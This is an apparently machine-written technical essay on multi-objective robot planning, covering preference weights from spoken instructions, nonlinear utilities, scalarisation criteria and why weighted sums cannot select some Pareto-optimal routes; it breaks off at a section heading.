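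The rescuers may not have been expressing preferences at all. A rescuer who says to search along the stream probably means that a fisherman is likely to be there, which is a fact about the world. Ray and colleagues considered treating the inputs as an estimate of the man's location, but chose to put them in the reward and keep the drone's uncertainty separate. They warn that the reward for finding him must therefore exceed the operator's reward for any square, or the drone may search favoured areas and ignore evidence about where he is.

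### Turning spoken instructions into weights

Most parents would tell the robot that the child is asleep. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024), in *Promptable Behaviors*, start from a similar case, in which a robot must find something in a house at midnight without disturbing a child who has just fallen asleep. They trained a single navigation policy with randomly drawn weights on its objectives, so a user can change its behaviour by changing the weights, without retraining it. ChatGPT translates the user's instruction into weights. For the quiet search, Hwang and colleagues suggest weights of 0 for saving time, 0.3 for exploring the house and 0.7 for safety. For a user in a hurry, all the weight goes on saving time.

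Because these weights change with the person's instructions, they can reflect a fact the robot doesn't know, which fixed weights cannot do.

The translation was only moderately accurate. The best of four ways of prompting ChatGPT produced weights with a cosine similarity of 0.61 to those chosen by human experts, where 1 would mean identical proportions. Weights obtained by asking users to compare 25 pairs of groups of trajectories reached 0.94. Five people also judged which of two trajectories better suited a described situation. They picked the intended trajectory 60% of the time when the weights came from language and 65% of the time when the weights came from group comparisons. Guessing would give 50%.

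The simulated robot also found its object less often when safety had priority, in 50% of runs compared with 60% under equal weights. The system has no measure of noise, and its safety objective penalises collisions and places where the robot could get stuck, so it would not reduce motor noise.

Hwang and colleagues assume that a user's preferences stay constant. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) instead presents a system that stores each instruction with the conditions in which it applies. The system was tested in an office, a home and a supermarket. A vision-language model uses images to describe the room type, lighting, nearby objects and any people. One language model turns the user's remark into a rule tied to those conditions. Another picks the rules that fit the current scene and sets four weights, for short routes, distance from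 obstacles, distance from people, and speed. The weights control a policy adapted from *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024), in which the rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions stay fixed whatever the user prefers.

The physical robot did respond to instructions. When users wanted it to keep away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the home. But when efficiency had priority in the home, it chose a shorter route and drove at 0.09 metres per second instead of its usual 0.24. Dividing distance by speed gives a trip of about 33 seconds, compared with about 14 for the ordinary one, although someone who asks a robot to be efficient probably wants it to arrive sooner.

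Some of the other results look better than they are. In the user study, 24 people rated the better of two language models 6.35 out of 7 for writing interpretable rules, but they read only the text and never saw the robot act on it. The vision model named the room correctly in 98.6% of test images but found only 53.6% of the objects. If it misses a person, or detects one who isn't there, the weights will reflect that mistake. It also takes almost 10 seconds to describe a scene, and setting the weights takes another 3. The robot keeps driving in the meantime. At its usual speed in the home, it would cover about 3 metres, nearly the whole test route.

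### Whether robots do as they are told

Even when a robot has the relevant instruction, it may not follow it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and words as input and output a robot's movements. The benchmark has 312 simulated tasks and 37 preferences. Some preferences concern motion, such as keeping away from part of the table, and some concern technique, such as picking up the mug by its handle. Others come from a user profile, such as using a coaster because the person likes to protect table surfaces. Each run is scored 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it satisfies the preference, and a run that fails the task scores 0.

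The best of six models completed 97.6% of tasks when it had no preference to follow. Given a preference, it completed 66.7% and scored 37.9% for satisfaction. When the preference was about technique, it completed every task but largely ignored the preference, scoring exactly 25% for satisfaction, which is what it would get from a mark of ¼ every time.

Training on demonstrations raised the satisfaction score to 82.5%, but the score fell to 28.4% when the same tasks and preferences appeared in a new layout. Li and colleagues also tested prompts that imply a preference by stating a fact, such as that a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch. On a set that mixed these prompts with more explicit ones, a model trained only on preference demonstrations scored 42.6%, and one also trained on ordinary demonstrations scored 70.1%. The higher score is encouraging because people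 in a household often imply preferences this way, but all the tests were in simulation.

Other training methods may transfer better to new tasks. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a model learned both to follow named preferences and to recognise them in demonstrations. After adapting to two new tasks, it followed the stated preference 83% and 90% of the time, compared with 52% and 50% when the same model was adapted using plain task instructions.

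### Unmentioned facts and misplaced instructions

All these methods depend on someone noticing that a fact matters. Parents may not mention that the child is asleep because it is obvious to them. The best evidence on how often people leave things out comes from software. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports that 56% of a sample of coding sessions began with instructions that omitted important requirements. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 AI models simulated tasks with unstated requirements that a model could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of the tasks.

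An agent can ask about a preference only if it notices that it is unsure. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate phones, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the option a user normally preferred was unavailable. They were less likely to ask when the only clue was in the context. The sleeping child is an example of a clue in the context, since nothing stops the robot from going past the door.

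The opposite mistake is to apply an instruction where it no longer fits. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight language models on 1,227 pairs of situations to see whether they could tell when a user's preference applied. The models tended to keep applying preferences when the context called for setting them aside.

Storing the context with the instruction helps only if the system stores the relevant part. Suppose that on a dark evening, while a child is asleep, a parent tells the robot to go slowly past the bedroom, and the robot records a rule to go slowly when the corridor is dark. It will then slow down needlessly on a dark winter afternoon when the bedroom is empty, and it may go too fast on a light summer evening when the child is asleep. If the parent had given the reason, the robot could have stored the correct condition, but it would still need a way to find out whether the child was asleep.

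## Nonlinear preferences

A weighted sum trades objectives off at a constant rate. If a minute counts as much as two units of disturbance on a short trip, it must also count as much as two units on a long trip or after a deadline has passed. People's tradeoffs often change with the situation, so a robot that uses a weighted sum can choose the wrong plan even with the right objectives and accurate measurements.

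### Common forms

Deadlines are the most familiar source of nonlinear preferences. If a parcel has to reach the study by noon, 11:40 is no better than 11:55, but 12:05 is much worse. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining company that earns money for each unit it digs up, but pays a penalty and loses some reputation if the total falls short of what it promised its customers. The unit that completes the contract is worth far more than the units before and after it.

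With diminishing returns, each further gain is worth less than the last. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that most people would take a guaranteed $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble pays $100,000 more on average. For most people, $2,000,000 is less than twice as good as $900,000.

Some objectives matter only together. Suppose a robot lays the table with $g_1$ plates and $g_2$ forks, and each guest needs one of each. The household cares about the number of complete place settings, which is $\min(g_1, g_2)$. Ten plates are useless without forks, and another fork helps only if there is a spare plate.

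People can also want a particular amount of something, such as five litres of water for the garden. Vamplew and colleagues suggest a utility of $-|\omega - g|$, where $\omega$ is the desired amount and $g$ is the amount obtained, partly to stop a machine from taking more of a shared resource than it needs. A planner that treated more water as better would discard the five-litre plan as dominated by a twenty-litre one.

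Sometimes a weighted sum is exactly right. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods traded on an open market, where each unit has a price and the utility is the sum of each good's price times its quantity.

### When a formula can add objectives up

Utility theory gives conditions under which a formula can score each objective separately and add the scores. Such a formula is called additive:

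$$U(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\big(f_i(p)\big).$$

The functions $u_i$ can be nonlinear, so an additive formula can represent a deadline. A weighted sum is the special case where every $u_i$ is linear.

When the planner knows exactly what each plan will produce, the main condition for an additive formula is mutual preferential independence. For any group of objectives, the person's ranking of plans that differ only in those objectives must stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. For example, suppose the objectives are plates, forks and minutes. If there are ten plates and three forks on the table, the guests would wait a minute for another fork, but if there are three of each, nobody would. The trade-off between forks and minutes depends on the number of plates, so no additive formula fits.

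If at least three objectives matter, each can vary continuously, and the person's preferences have no sudden jumps, mutual preferential independence guarantees that an additive formula exists. With two objectives it is too weak, because it says little more than that less time is better at every level of disturbance. The theory then needs a further condition, called the Thomsen condition. Write $(x, y)$ for a plan's time and disturbance, and $\sim$ for "equally good". The condition is

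$$(x_1, y_2) \sim (x_2, y_1) \ \text{ and } \ (x_2, y_3) \sim (x_3, y_2) \ \Longrightarrow \ (x_1, y_3) \sim (x_3, y_1).$$

Every additive formula satisfies this condition. If we write the first two statements as equations between scores and add them, the terms in $x_2$ and $y_2$ cancel, leaving the third statement.

When plans have uncertain results, an additive formula needs a stronger condition, called additive independence. The person's preferences between gambles must depend only on the odds for each objective separately, not on which values occur together. We can test this by offering someone two coin flips. The first gives ten plates and ten forks on heads and nothing on tails. The second gives ten plates on heads and ten forks on tails. Both offer a 50% chance of ten plates and a 50% chance of ten forks, so any additive formula scores them equally. But anyone laying a table would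 prefer the first flip, because only that one can produce complete place settings.

A preference can meet the condition for guaranteed results and fail the one for gambles. Suppose utility is the product $g_1 g_2$, with both values positive. Since $\log(g_1 g_2) = \log g_1 + \log g_2$, a planner choosing between guaranteed results can add logarithms and get the same ranking. But a coin flip between (1, 1) and (9, 9) has an average product of 41, while a coin flip between (1, 9) and (9, 1) has an average product of 9. The average sum of logarithms is the same for both flips.

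Additive independence still allows the utility of each objective to be nonlinear, so a weighted sum requires the stronger condition that preferences depend only on each objective's average. Skalse and Abate describe a theorem of this kind by the economist John Harsanyi about combining several people's utilities. Suppose that whenever two gambles give every individual the same average utility, they also give the group the same average utility. Then the group's utility must be a linear combination of the individual ones. If we replace the individuals with objectives, a deadline breaks this condition. For example, if the deadline is between 10 and 15 minutes, a trip that always takes 10 minutes has the same average time as one that takes 5 or 15 with equal probability, even though only the second can be late.

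### Weights that fail in another building

Suppose a robot delivers parcels for someone who doesn't mind how long a delivery takes, up to 10 minutes. This person assigns a penalty of 5 to each minute past 10 and a penalty of 1 to each unit of disturbance. The robot has two possible plans in each of two buildings.

| Building | Minutes | Disturbance | Cost of lateness | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
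| First | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| First | 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Second | 11 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Second | 14 | 3 | 20 | 23 |

In the first building, the person prefers (9, 3), accepting 3 more minutes to avoid 5 units of disturbance. The second building has the same plans with five minutes added to each, but there the person prefers (11, 8), accepting 5 more units of disturbance to save 3 minutes.

Let the weights be $w_t$ on minutes and $w_d$ on disturbance. A weighted sum picks the right plan in the first building only if

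$$9w_t + 3w_d < 6w_t + 8w_d, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 3w_t < 5w_d.$$

In the second building it needs

$$11w_t + 8w_d < 14w_t + 3w_d, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 5w_d < 3w_t.$$

No weights satisfy both.

An engineer who tuned the robot in the first building wouldn't notice a problem. Weights of 0 on minutes and 1 on disturbance give the person's exact costs for every trip of up to ten minutes. With the same weights in the second building, the robot picks (14, 3), with a regret of 10. Weights of 5 and 1 rank all trips longer than ten minutes correctly, but with them the robot picks (6, 8) in the first building, with a regret of 5. Collecting more choices from both buildings wouldn't help, because weights that fit the choices from one building contradict the choices from the other.

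This person's preference is additive, since the total is a lateness cost plus a disturbance cost. An engineer can therefore repair the formula by replacing "minutes" with "minutes past 10", after which weights of 5 and 1 work in both buildings. That requires knowing where the deadline falls. For plates and forks, no change to either objective alone would work, because the value of each depends on the other. (Weights can also fail within one building, since some Pareto-optimal plans, such as route B in the earlier parcel example, win under no weights at all.)

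### Three places to apply the utility

When results vary from run to run, an engineer also has to decide where to apply a nonlinear utility. Let $R_t$ be the list of objective values the robot collects at step $t$, and let $G = \sum_t R_t$ be the total for a run.

| Criterion | Name in the literature | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | Scalarised expected returns | $u(\mathbb{E}[G])$ |
| Whole run | Expected scalarised returns | $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$ |
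| Each step | Returns of scalarised rewards | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t u(R_t)\big]$ |

If $u$ is a weighted sum, all three formulas give the same number. Otherwise they can favour different policies.

Suppose the utility is again $\min(g_1, g_2)$. One policy is a fair gamble each evening between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and another always produces (4, 4). The gamble's average result is (5, 5), which has a utility of 5, so it ranks above the sure (4, 4) under the average-result criterion. Under the whole-run criterion, each evening is scored separately. Both outcomes of the gamble have a utility of 0, because plates without forks or forks without plates make no complete place settings, so the sure (4, 4) ranks higher.

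Scoring the average result would be right if the robot were stocking a cupboard from which someone later laid the tables. Hayes and colleagues make a similar distinction with a commuter. The average matters if the employer is flexible, because early days can make up for late ones, but each journey matters if the employer fines every late arrival.

Under the average-result criterion, a robot may even have reason to create the gamble itself by tossing a coin each evening. Hayes and colleagues note that policies that choose actions at random can be strictly better than any deterministic policy, but that patients would probably object to having their medicine chosen at random.

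Scoring whole runs doesn't always favour the safer option. The minimum is a concave function, so variation can only lower its average, but variation can raise the average of a convex utility. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) uses $u = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ to compare two gambles. One gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The other gives (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The steadier gamble scores higher under the average-result criterion, by 18 to 12.02, but the riskier one scores higher under the whole-run criterion, by 19.4 to 19.

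Scoring each step suits harms that happen all at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps don't add up to one violent crash. Scoring each step would be wrong for laying a table. A robot that brings ten plates on one trip and ten forks on the next has completed ten place settings, but if each trip is scored by the smaller of the two counts, its total is $\min(10, 0) + \min(0, 10) = 0$.

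### Why step-by-step planning breaks

Many planners use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the goal. For each state $s$, the planner finds the best total obtainable from there onwards, using the answers it already has for the states that can follow:

$$V(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r + V(s')\big],$$

where $a$ is an action, $r$ is its immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation. The planner can ignore whatever the robot has already collected, because in a sum it adds the same amount to every option.

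When the utility for the whole run is nonlinear, the best option can depend on what has already happened. Suppose the parcel robot takes a lift and then chooses between a quiet route and a noisy one. If the lift came at once, the quiet route ends the trip at (9, 3) and the noisy route at (6, 8), and the quiet route is better. If the robot waited five minutes for the lift, the totals are (14, 3) and (11, 8), and the noisy route is better. The robot makes the choice from the same place in both cases, so a planner that stores one best action for each place will get one of them wrong.

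Hayes and colleagues express the problem as an inequality. Let $R^-$ be what the robot has collected so far and $F$ what it will collect from now on. In general,

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[u(R^- + F)\big] \neq u(R^-) + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[u(F)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the robot follows from now on. The right-hand side is what a planner would compute if it scored the past and the future separately.

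The usual repair is to make the accumulated result part of the state, which Vamplew and colleagues say may be necessary in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* for methods that rely on the Bellman equation. If $z$ is the total so far, the planner solves

$$V(s, z) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(s', z + r)\big], \qquad V(s_{\text{end}}, z) = u(z).$$

It can now store one action for leaving the lift after a minute and another for leaving it after six.

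Adding accumulated objectives to the state makes the planning problem much larger. If a map has 1,000 positions and each of $n$ accumulated objectives can take $K$ values, there are $1{,}000 \times K^n$ states. Two objectives with 100 values each turn 1,000 states into 10 million. The parcel robot needs far fewer. Its penalty for disturbance is linear, so the planner can ignore the disturbance so far. Every minute past ten adds the same penalty, so the planner only has to distinguish whole minutes from 0 to 9 and "10 or more", which gives 11,000 states.

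The each-step criterion works unchanged, since $u(R_t)$ is already a number that the planner can add up. Under the average-result criterion, the value of one run depends on what would happen in the others, so the planner needs more than a memory of the past. In the gamble with plates and forks, for example, ten plates tonight are useful only because the robot would bring ten forks on some other night.

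Designers often add small extra rewards to guide a robot while it learns, and under certain conditions these leave the best policy unchanged. Vamplew and colleagues warn that this may no longer hold once a nonlinear utility is applied to them, so the designer may have to treat the extra rewards as a separate objective.

### Three workers and three toxic tasks

Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems need all three criteria at once. A toxic substance can harm someone through one large dose, through a build-up over a month, or through small doses over many months. In their simulation, a company assigns three workers to three tasks each day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task times one minus the worker's skill, plus random noise, and never less than zero. Without the noise, the doses are:

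| Worker | Skill | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each worker gets a score between 0 and 1, which drops steeply around a threshold of 25 units for a day or 400 for a month. The utility is the sum of the three scores. The each-step criterion uses the daily utility. The whole-run criterion applies the monthly utility to each month, and the average-result criterion applies it to the average month. The combined criterion multiplies the three results.

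| Criterion | Policy learned |
|---|---|
| Each step | Keeps workers on the tasks that match their skill |
| Whole run | Rotates workers so that all three end the month near 400, sometimes exceeding the daily limit |
| Average result | Rotates workers 1 and 2 to protect them, at worker 3's expense |
| Combined | Shuffles the workers, but gives worker 3 the most toxic task even more often |

Mertens and colleagues describe the workers as safe under the each-step and whole-run policies, but the doses suggest otherwise for the each-step policy. If worker 1 does task 1 every day, no daily dose is likely to be dangerous, but the monthly total is about 525. No schedule brings all three average totals below 400, although rotation can bring them to within about 15 units of it. Mertens and colleagues sensibly conclude from the combined result that the company needs more workers or better protection.

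The experiment is weaker evidence about how the criteria themselves differ. Three workers at the monthly threshold score half a point each, or 1.5 in total. If worker 3 did the most toxic task every day, that worker would score almost nothing, but the other two could score about 1.9 between them. The whole-run criterion, as defined here, therefore also ranks sacrificing worker 3 above the rotation that its algorithm learned. Each criterion had a different learning algorithm, so some of the differences in the table probably come from the algorithms. Mertens and colleagues ran each algorithm with only three random seeds, on one invented workplace, and call the result an illustrative proof of concept.

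The combined formula also lets the safety of two workers offset serious harm to another. It multiplies the three utilities, which stops the policy from neglecting a timescale entirely, but it still adds the workers' scores within each timescale. More runs wouldn't fix this, but a utility that depended on the worst-off worker would have favoured rotation.

### Whether one reward is enough

Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether a robot ever needs more than one reward signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) trace one side of the dispute to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman's "reward hypothesis", the idea that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

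*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the different claim that maximising such a reward in a rich enough environment would produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, and encourage children to make less mess.

Their best argument for a single reward is its generality. A method that can maximise any reward also covers the special cases, whereas a method built for several objectives or for avoiding risk may not work elsewhere. They add that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. Their definition also lets the environment depend on everything that has happened so far, so the environment could give no reward until the end of a run and then give a reward of $u(G)$, which would handle any whole-run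 utility.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that methods for lists of rewards are more general, because a single reward is just a list with one entry. It also makes a practical argument, which I think is stronger for household robots, that people change their minds. If a baby arrives and avoiding disturbance becomes more important, a robot that has learned about time and disturbance separately can adapt almost immediately, while one that has only seen their total has no basis for working out what to change.

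Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds. Silver and colleagues imagine that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this example to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They accept that a single reward could in principle lead an agent to develop its own internal objectives, but argue that having designers specify several objectives directly is easier and safer.

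Later mathematical results support parts of both positions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which shares two authors with *Reward is enough*, shows that some tasks cannot be expressed with any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current step. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a task is expressible and construct a reward if it is.

Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on their average results under several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Except in trivial cases, then, no Markov reward can rank policies by their worst objective or by how many thresholds they meet. They concede that some Markov reward can always make a chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But robots rarely find the optimal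 policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank suboptimal policies correctly.

Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward's total can equal a nonlinear function of another reward's total across all possible runs, at least with the discount rates that engineers normally use. Their theorem keeps the set of states fixed. If the state includes the accumulated result, a single reward can express such a utility over whole runs, so the theorem need not contradict what Silver and colleagues say about risk-averse preferences.

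Even with extra memory, a single reward can't express the average-result criterion. In the plates and forks example, that criterion gives (10, 0) and (0, 10) a utility of 0 each, but gives a coin flip between them a utility of 5. Under any single reward, the expected total for a coin flip is halfway between the totals for its two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. Preferring the coin flip to both outcomes violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns mixtures of gambles and is separate from the independence of objectives. According to Skalse and Abate, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from the standard axioms and adds one more to establish when a reward can express a preference. An engineer can often avoid the difficulty by treating a whole month as one run, but this requires a longer memory.

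Several rewards can express more preferences than one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any given set of acceptable deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards picks out that set. But *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and finds none that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

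Subramani and colleagues also point out that many methods for learning rewards from people assume that a single Markov reward can represent what the person wants. If such a method treated every minute alike and learned from the parcel customer's choices in both buildings, it would keep adjusting its weights to fit a preference that no weights can match.

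## Weighted sums and the plans they cannot select

Most robot planners use weighted sums, mainly because they are convenient, even though weighted sums can never select some Pareto-optimal plans, such as route B in the parcel example. Razzaq and colleagues describe the weighted sum as the most common way to combine several objectives in motion planning. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with an uncertain model of the world, calls weighted sums, or linear scalarisations, "by far the most popular" for multi-objective decision problems.

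### Why planners use weighted sums

On a network of corridors, a planner can give each link one combined cost and run an ordinary shortest-path search, because the order of addition makes no difference:

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_{e \in P} f_i(e) = \sum_{e \in P} \Big( \sum_i w_i f_i(e) \Big).$$

Here $P$ is a path and $e$ is a link on it. Kalavadia and colleagues point out that the search then takes polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the map gets bigger.

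Weighted sums also suit trajectory optimisers, which start with a rough motion and improve it in small steps. At each step the optimiser uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, so an engineer can add an objective without reworking the others.

Weighted sums also make preferences easier to learn. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, attribute the method's popularity to its linear structure, which allows efficient algorithms both for planning and for learning from people. For example, suppose the parcel customer chooses route C (10 minutes, disturbance 1) over route A (1 minute, disturbance 10). If $w$ is the weight on minutes and $1 - w$ the weight on disturbance, then

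$$10w + (1 - w) < w + 10(1 - w), \quad \text{so} \quad w < 0.5.$$

One answer has ruled out half the possible weights. With more objectives, each answer still cuts the set of remaining weights along a flat boundary, which makes the set easy to track.

### Positive weights give a Pareto-optimal plan

To prove that positive weights always give a Pareto-optimal plan, suppose that plan $p$ has the lowest score but plan $q$ dominates it. Then $w_i f_i(q) \le w_i f_i(p)$ for every objective $i$. The inequality is strict for at least one objective, because $q$ is strictly better there and the weight is positive. Summing over the objectives gives $J(q) < J(p)$, which contradicts the assumption that $p$ has the lowest score.

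The proof fails if a weight is zero. Suppose two routes through the living room each take one minute, with disturbances of 10 and 12, and disturbance has a weight of zero. The routes score equally, so the planner may return the noisier one even though the other dominates it. Leaving an objective out of the formula has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so a robot whose formula omits disturbance can disturb people for no benefit.

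If only one plan has the lowest score, it is Pareto-optimal even when some weights are zero, because any plan that dominated it would score at least as well. Wilde and colleagues state the guarantee for all weights from 0 to 1, which overlooks ties. (Ties don't matter under Razzaq and colleagues' stricter definition of dominance. Any weights will then do, as long as they are not all zero.)

### Why no weights select route B

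The guarantee does not work in reverse, because a plan can be Pareto-optimal without having the lowest score under any weights. Route B takes 6 minutes and has a disturbance of 6. With weight $w$ on minutes, the three scores are

$$J(A) = 10 - 9w, \qquad J(B) = 6, \qquad J(C) = 1 + 9w.$$

The scores of A and C always add up to 11, so the lower of the two is never above 5.5. B scores 6 whatever the weights, so at least one of the other two always has a lower, and therefore better, score. When $w$ is between 4/9 and 5/9, B has the worst score of the three.

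This does no harm if the customer's preference is a weighted sum, because that customer would never want B. But suppose that each extra minute bothers the customer more than the last, as does each extra unit of disturbance, so that the customer's dissatisfaction is the sum of the squares of the two quantities. Dissatisfaction is then 101 for A and for C, and 72 for B. A planner that uses a weighted sum of minutes and disturbance will have a regret of 29 whatever its weights.

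As with the two buildings, no weights fit this customer's choices. Choosing B over A requires $w$ to be below 4/9, and choosing B over C requires $w$ to be above 5/9.

An engineer who knew about the squares could put them in the formula, and equal weights would then select B. But the squares apply to the totals for the whole trip, so the planner could no longer give each link a fixed value and run an ordinary shortest-path search. Other nonlinear utilities cause the same problem.

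### The geometry of the gap

We can also see the problem on a graph. Put minutes on the horizontal axis and disturbance on the vertical axis, and mark each route as a point. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line,

$$w x + (1 - w) y = c,$$

and a lower score $c$ moves the line towards the origin. To find the best plan, start the line at the origin and push it outwards, without changing its slope, until it first touches a point. Changing the weights tilts the line.

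A gently sloping line touches C first, and a steep one touches A first. With equal weights, the line reaches both at once, at $x + y = 11$. B is at (6, 6), where $x + y = 12$, so it lies behind the line joining A and C, and the moving line never reaches it first, whatever its slope. If B took 4 minutes instead of 6, it would be in front of the line joining A and C, and some weights would select it.

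Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, use a geometrical argument to explain why weighted sums reach all parts of the front only when the front is convex. For planning on a network, Kalavadia and colleagues say that weighted sums can select only the non-dominated plans on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points. A point on a flat part of that boundary is a borderline case. For example, a route at (5.5, 5.5) would tie with A and C at equal weights and lose to one of them at any other weights, so an engineer would find it only by luck.

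Obstacles often produce such gaps. Suppose a robot can cross an open room by two paths, one shorter and the other farther from people. It can also take a path halfway between them, which is no longer than their average length, so it can usually find a reasonable compromise. If a large table stands between the two paths, it blocks the halfway path, and the remaining routes fall into two families, one on each side of the table. The robot can adjust a path gradually within a family but not from one family to the other, and there may be no good compromise between them.

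Wilde and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that has to go between or around two obstacles while keeping its path short and staying far from them. They tried 200 random sets of weights and obtained only nine distinct trade-offs. Finer tuning would not have filled the large gap in the middle, since no weights select the plans there. On a cluttered indoor map, Kalavadia and colleagues ran 2,000 trials with random weights and found 15 distinct Pareto-optimal routes, compared with 69 when they used a weighted maximum. The weighted sum missed a family of routes between obstacles that were among the more balanced ones.

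### When weights can reach every trade-off

Every Pareto-optimal plan minimizes some weighted sum of the objectives, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, if two conditions hold. The set of plans must be convex, meaning any blend of two available plans is also available. Each objective must also be convex, meaning a blend never scores higher than the average of the two plans' scores, weighted in the same proportions as the blend.

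To see why, suppose we shade every point on the graph that some plan matches or beats. Under the two conditions, the shaded region is convex, and each Pareto-optimal plan lies on its edge. Convexity means that through any point on the edge we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. Because the region extends upwards and to the right without limit, this line cannot slope upwards, so its slope corresponds to non-negative weights.

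If either condition fails, the guarantee disappears, but there need not be a gap. Let a plan be a number $x$ between 0 and 1, with objectives

$$f_1(x) = \sqrt{x}, \qquad f_2(x) = (1 - \sqrt{x})^2.$$

The first objective is not convex. At $x = 0.5$, halfway between the plans 0 and 1, it is about 0.71, which is higher than the average of its values at the two ends, 0.5. But write $u$ for $\sqrt{x}$. The front is the set of points $(u, (1 - u)^2)$, which is a convex curve, and the weighted sum is

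$$w u + (1 - w)(1 - u)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is lowest at $u$ when

$$w = \frac{2(1 - u)}{3 - 2u}.$$

As $u$ goes from 0 to 1, this weight falls from 2/3 to 0. Every trade-off is therefore reachable, although the one at $u = 1$ requires a weight of zero on $f_1$.

This contradicts a proposition by Wilde and colleagues that a single non-convex objective is enough to make the weighted sum miss some Pareto-optimal plans. Kalavadia and colleagues correctly apply the condition to the Pareto front instead of to the individual objectives. Describing each plan by $u$ instead of $x$ would make both objectives convex without changing the available trade-offs, so the shape of an objective's formula can't determine whether the weighted sum misses Pareto-optimal plans.

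*A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) compares two problems with the same available plans, all Pareto-optimal. In the convex problem, positive weights select a plan from the interior of the set. In the non-convex problem, the same plan has the highest weighted cost, so an optimiser would move away from it.

A network of corridors never meets the first condition, because half of one route plus half of another is not a route. An engineer who plans on a network therefore has to check the front itself for gaps.

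### Tossing a coin between routes

One reply is that route B is unnecessary if the robot can choose at random. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C averages 5.5 minutes and a disturbance of 5.5, which beats B on both objectives.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes that if policies can choose actions at random, the average results they can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no gaps. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with $K$ objectives, a robot never needs to mix more than $K$ deterministic policies, as long as the person always prefers a lower average cost on each objective. With two objectives, a planner can use weighted sums to find routes at the corners of the polytope, then mix two of them to achieve average results between those corners.

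This is the average-result criterion again. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) recommends it when the robot will use a policy many times and the results add up, as they do for a building manager who looks only at monthly totals. Over 100 deliveries, tossing the coin gives about 550 minutes and 550 units of disturbance, compared with 600 of each for route B. Alternating between A and C would give the same averages without a coin.

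The reply fails for someone who cares about each trip, because no single trip takes 5.5 minutes with a disturbance of 5.5. For the customer who adds the squares of time and disturbance, every trip totals 101 whichever way the coin lands, compared with 72 for B. The reply also fails if each parcel has to arrive within 8 minutes and the family will not tolerate a disturbance above 8. Route B always meets both limits, while either route the coin picks breaks one of them.

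Most household requests seem closer to these cases than to the building manager's. If the robot interrupts someone's phone call today, a quiet delivery tomorrow does little to make up for it, especially if that delivery is for somebody else.

### Units and normalisation

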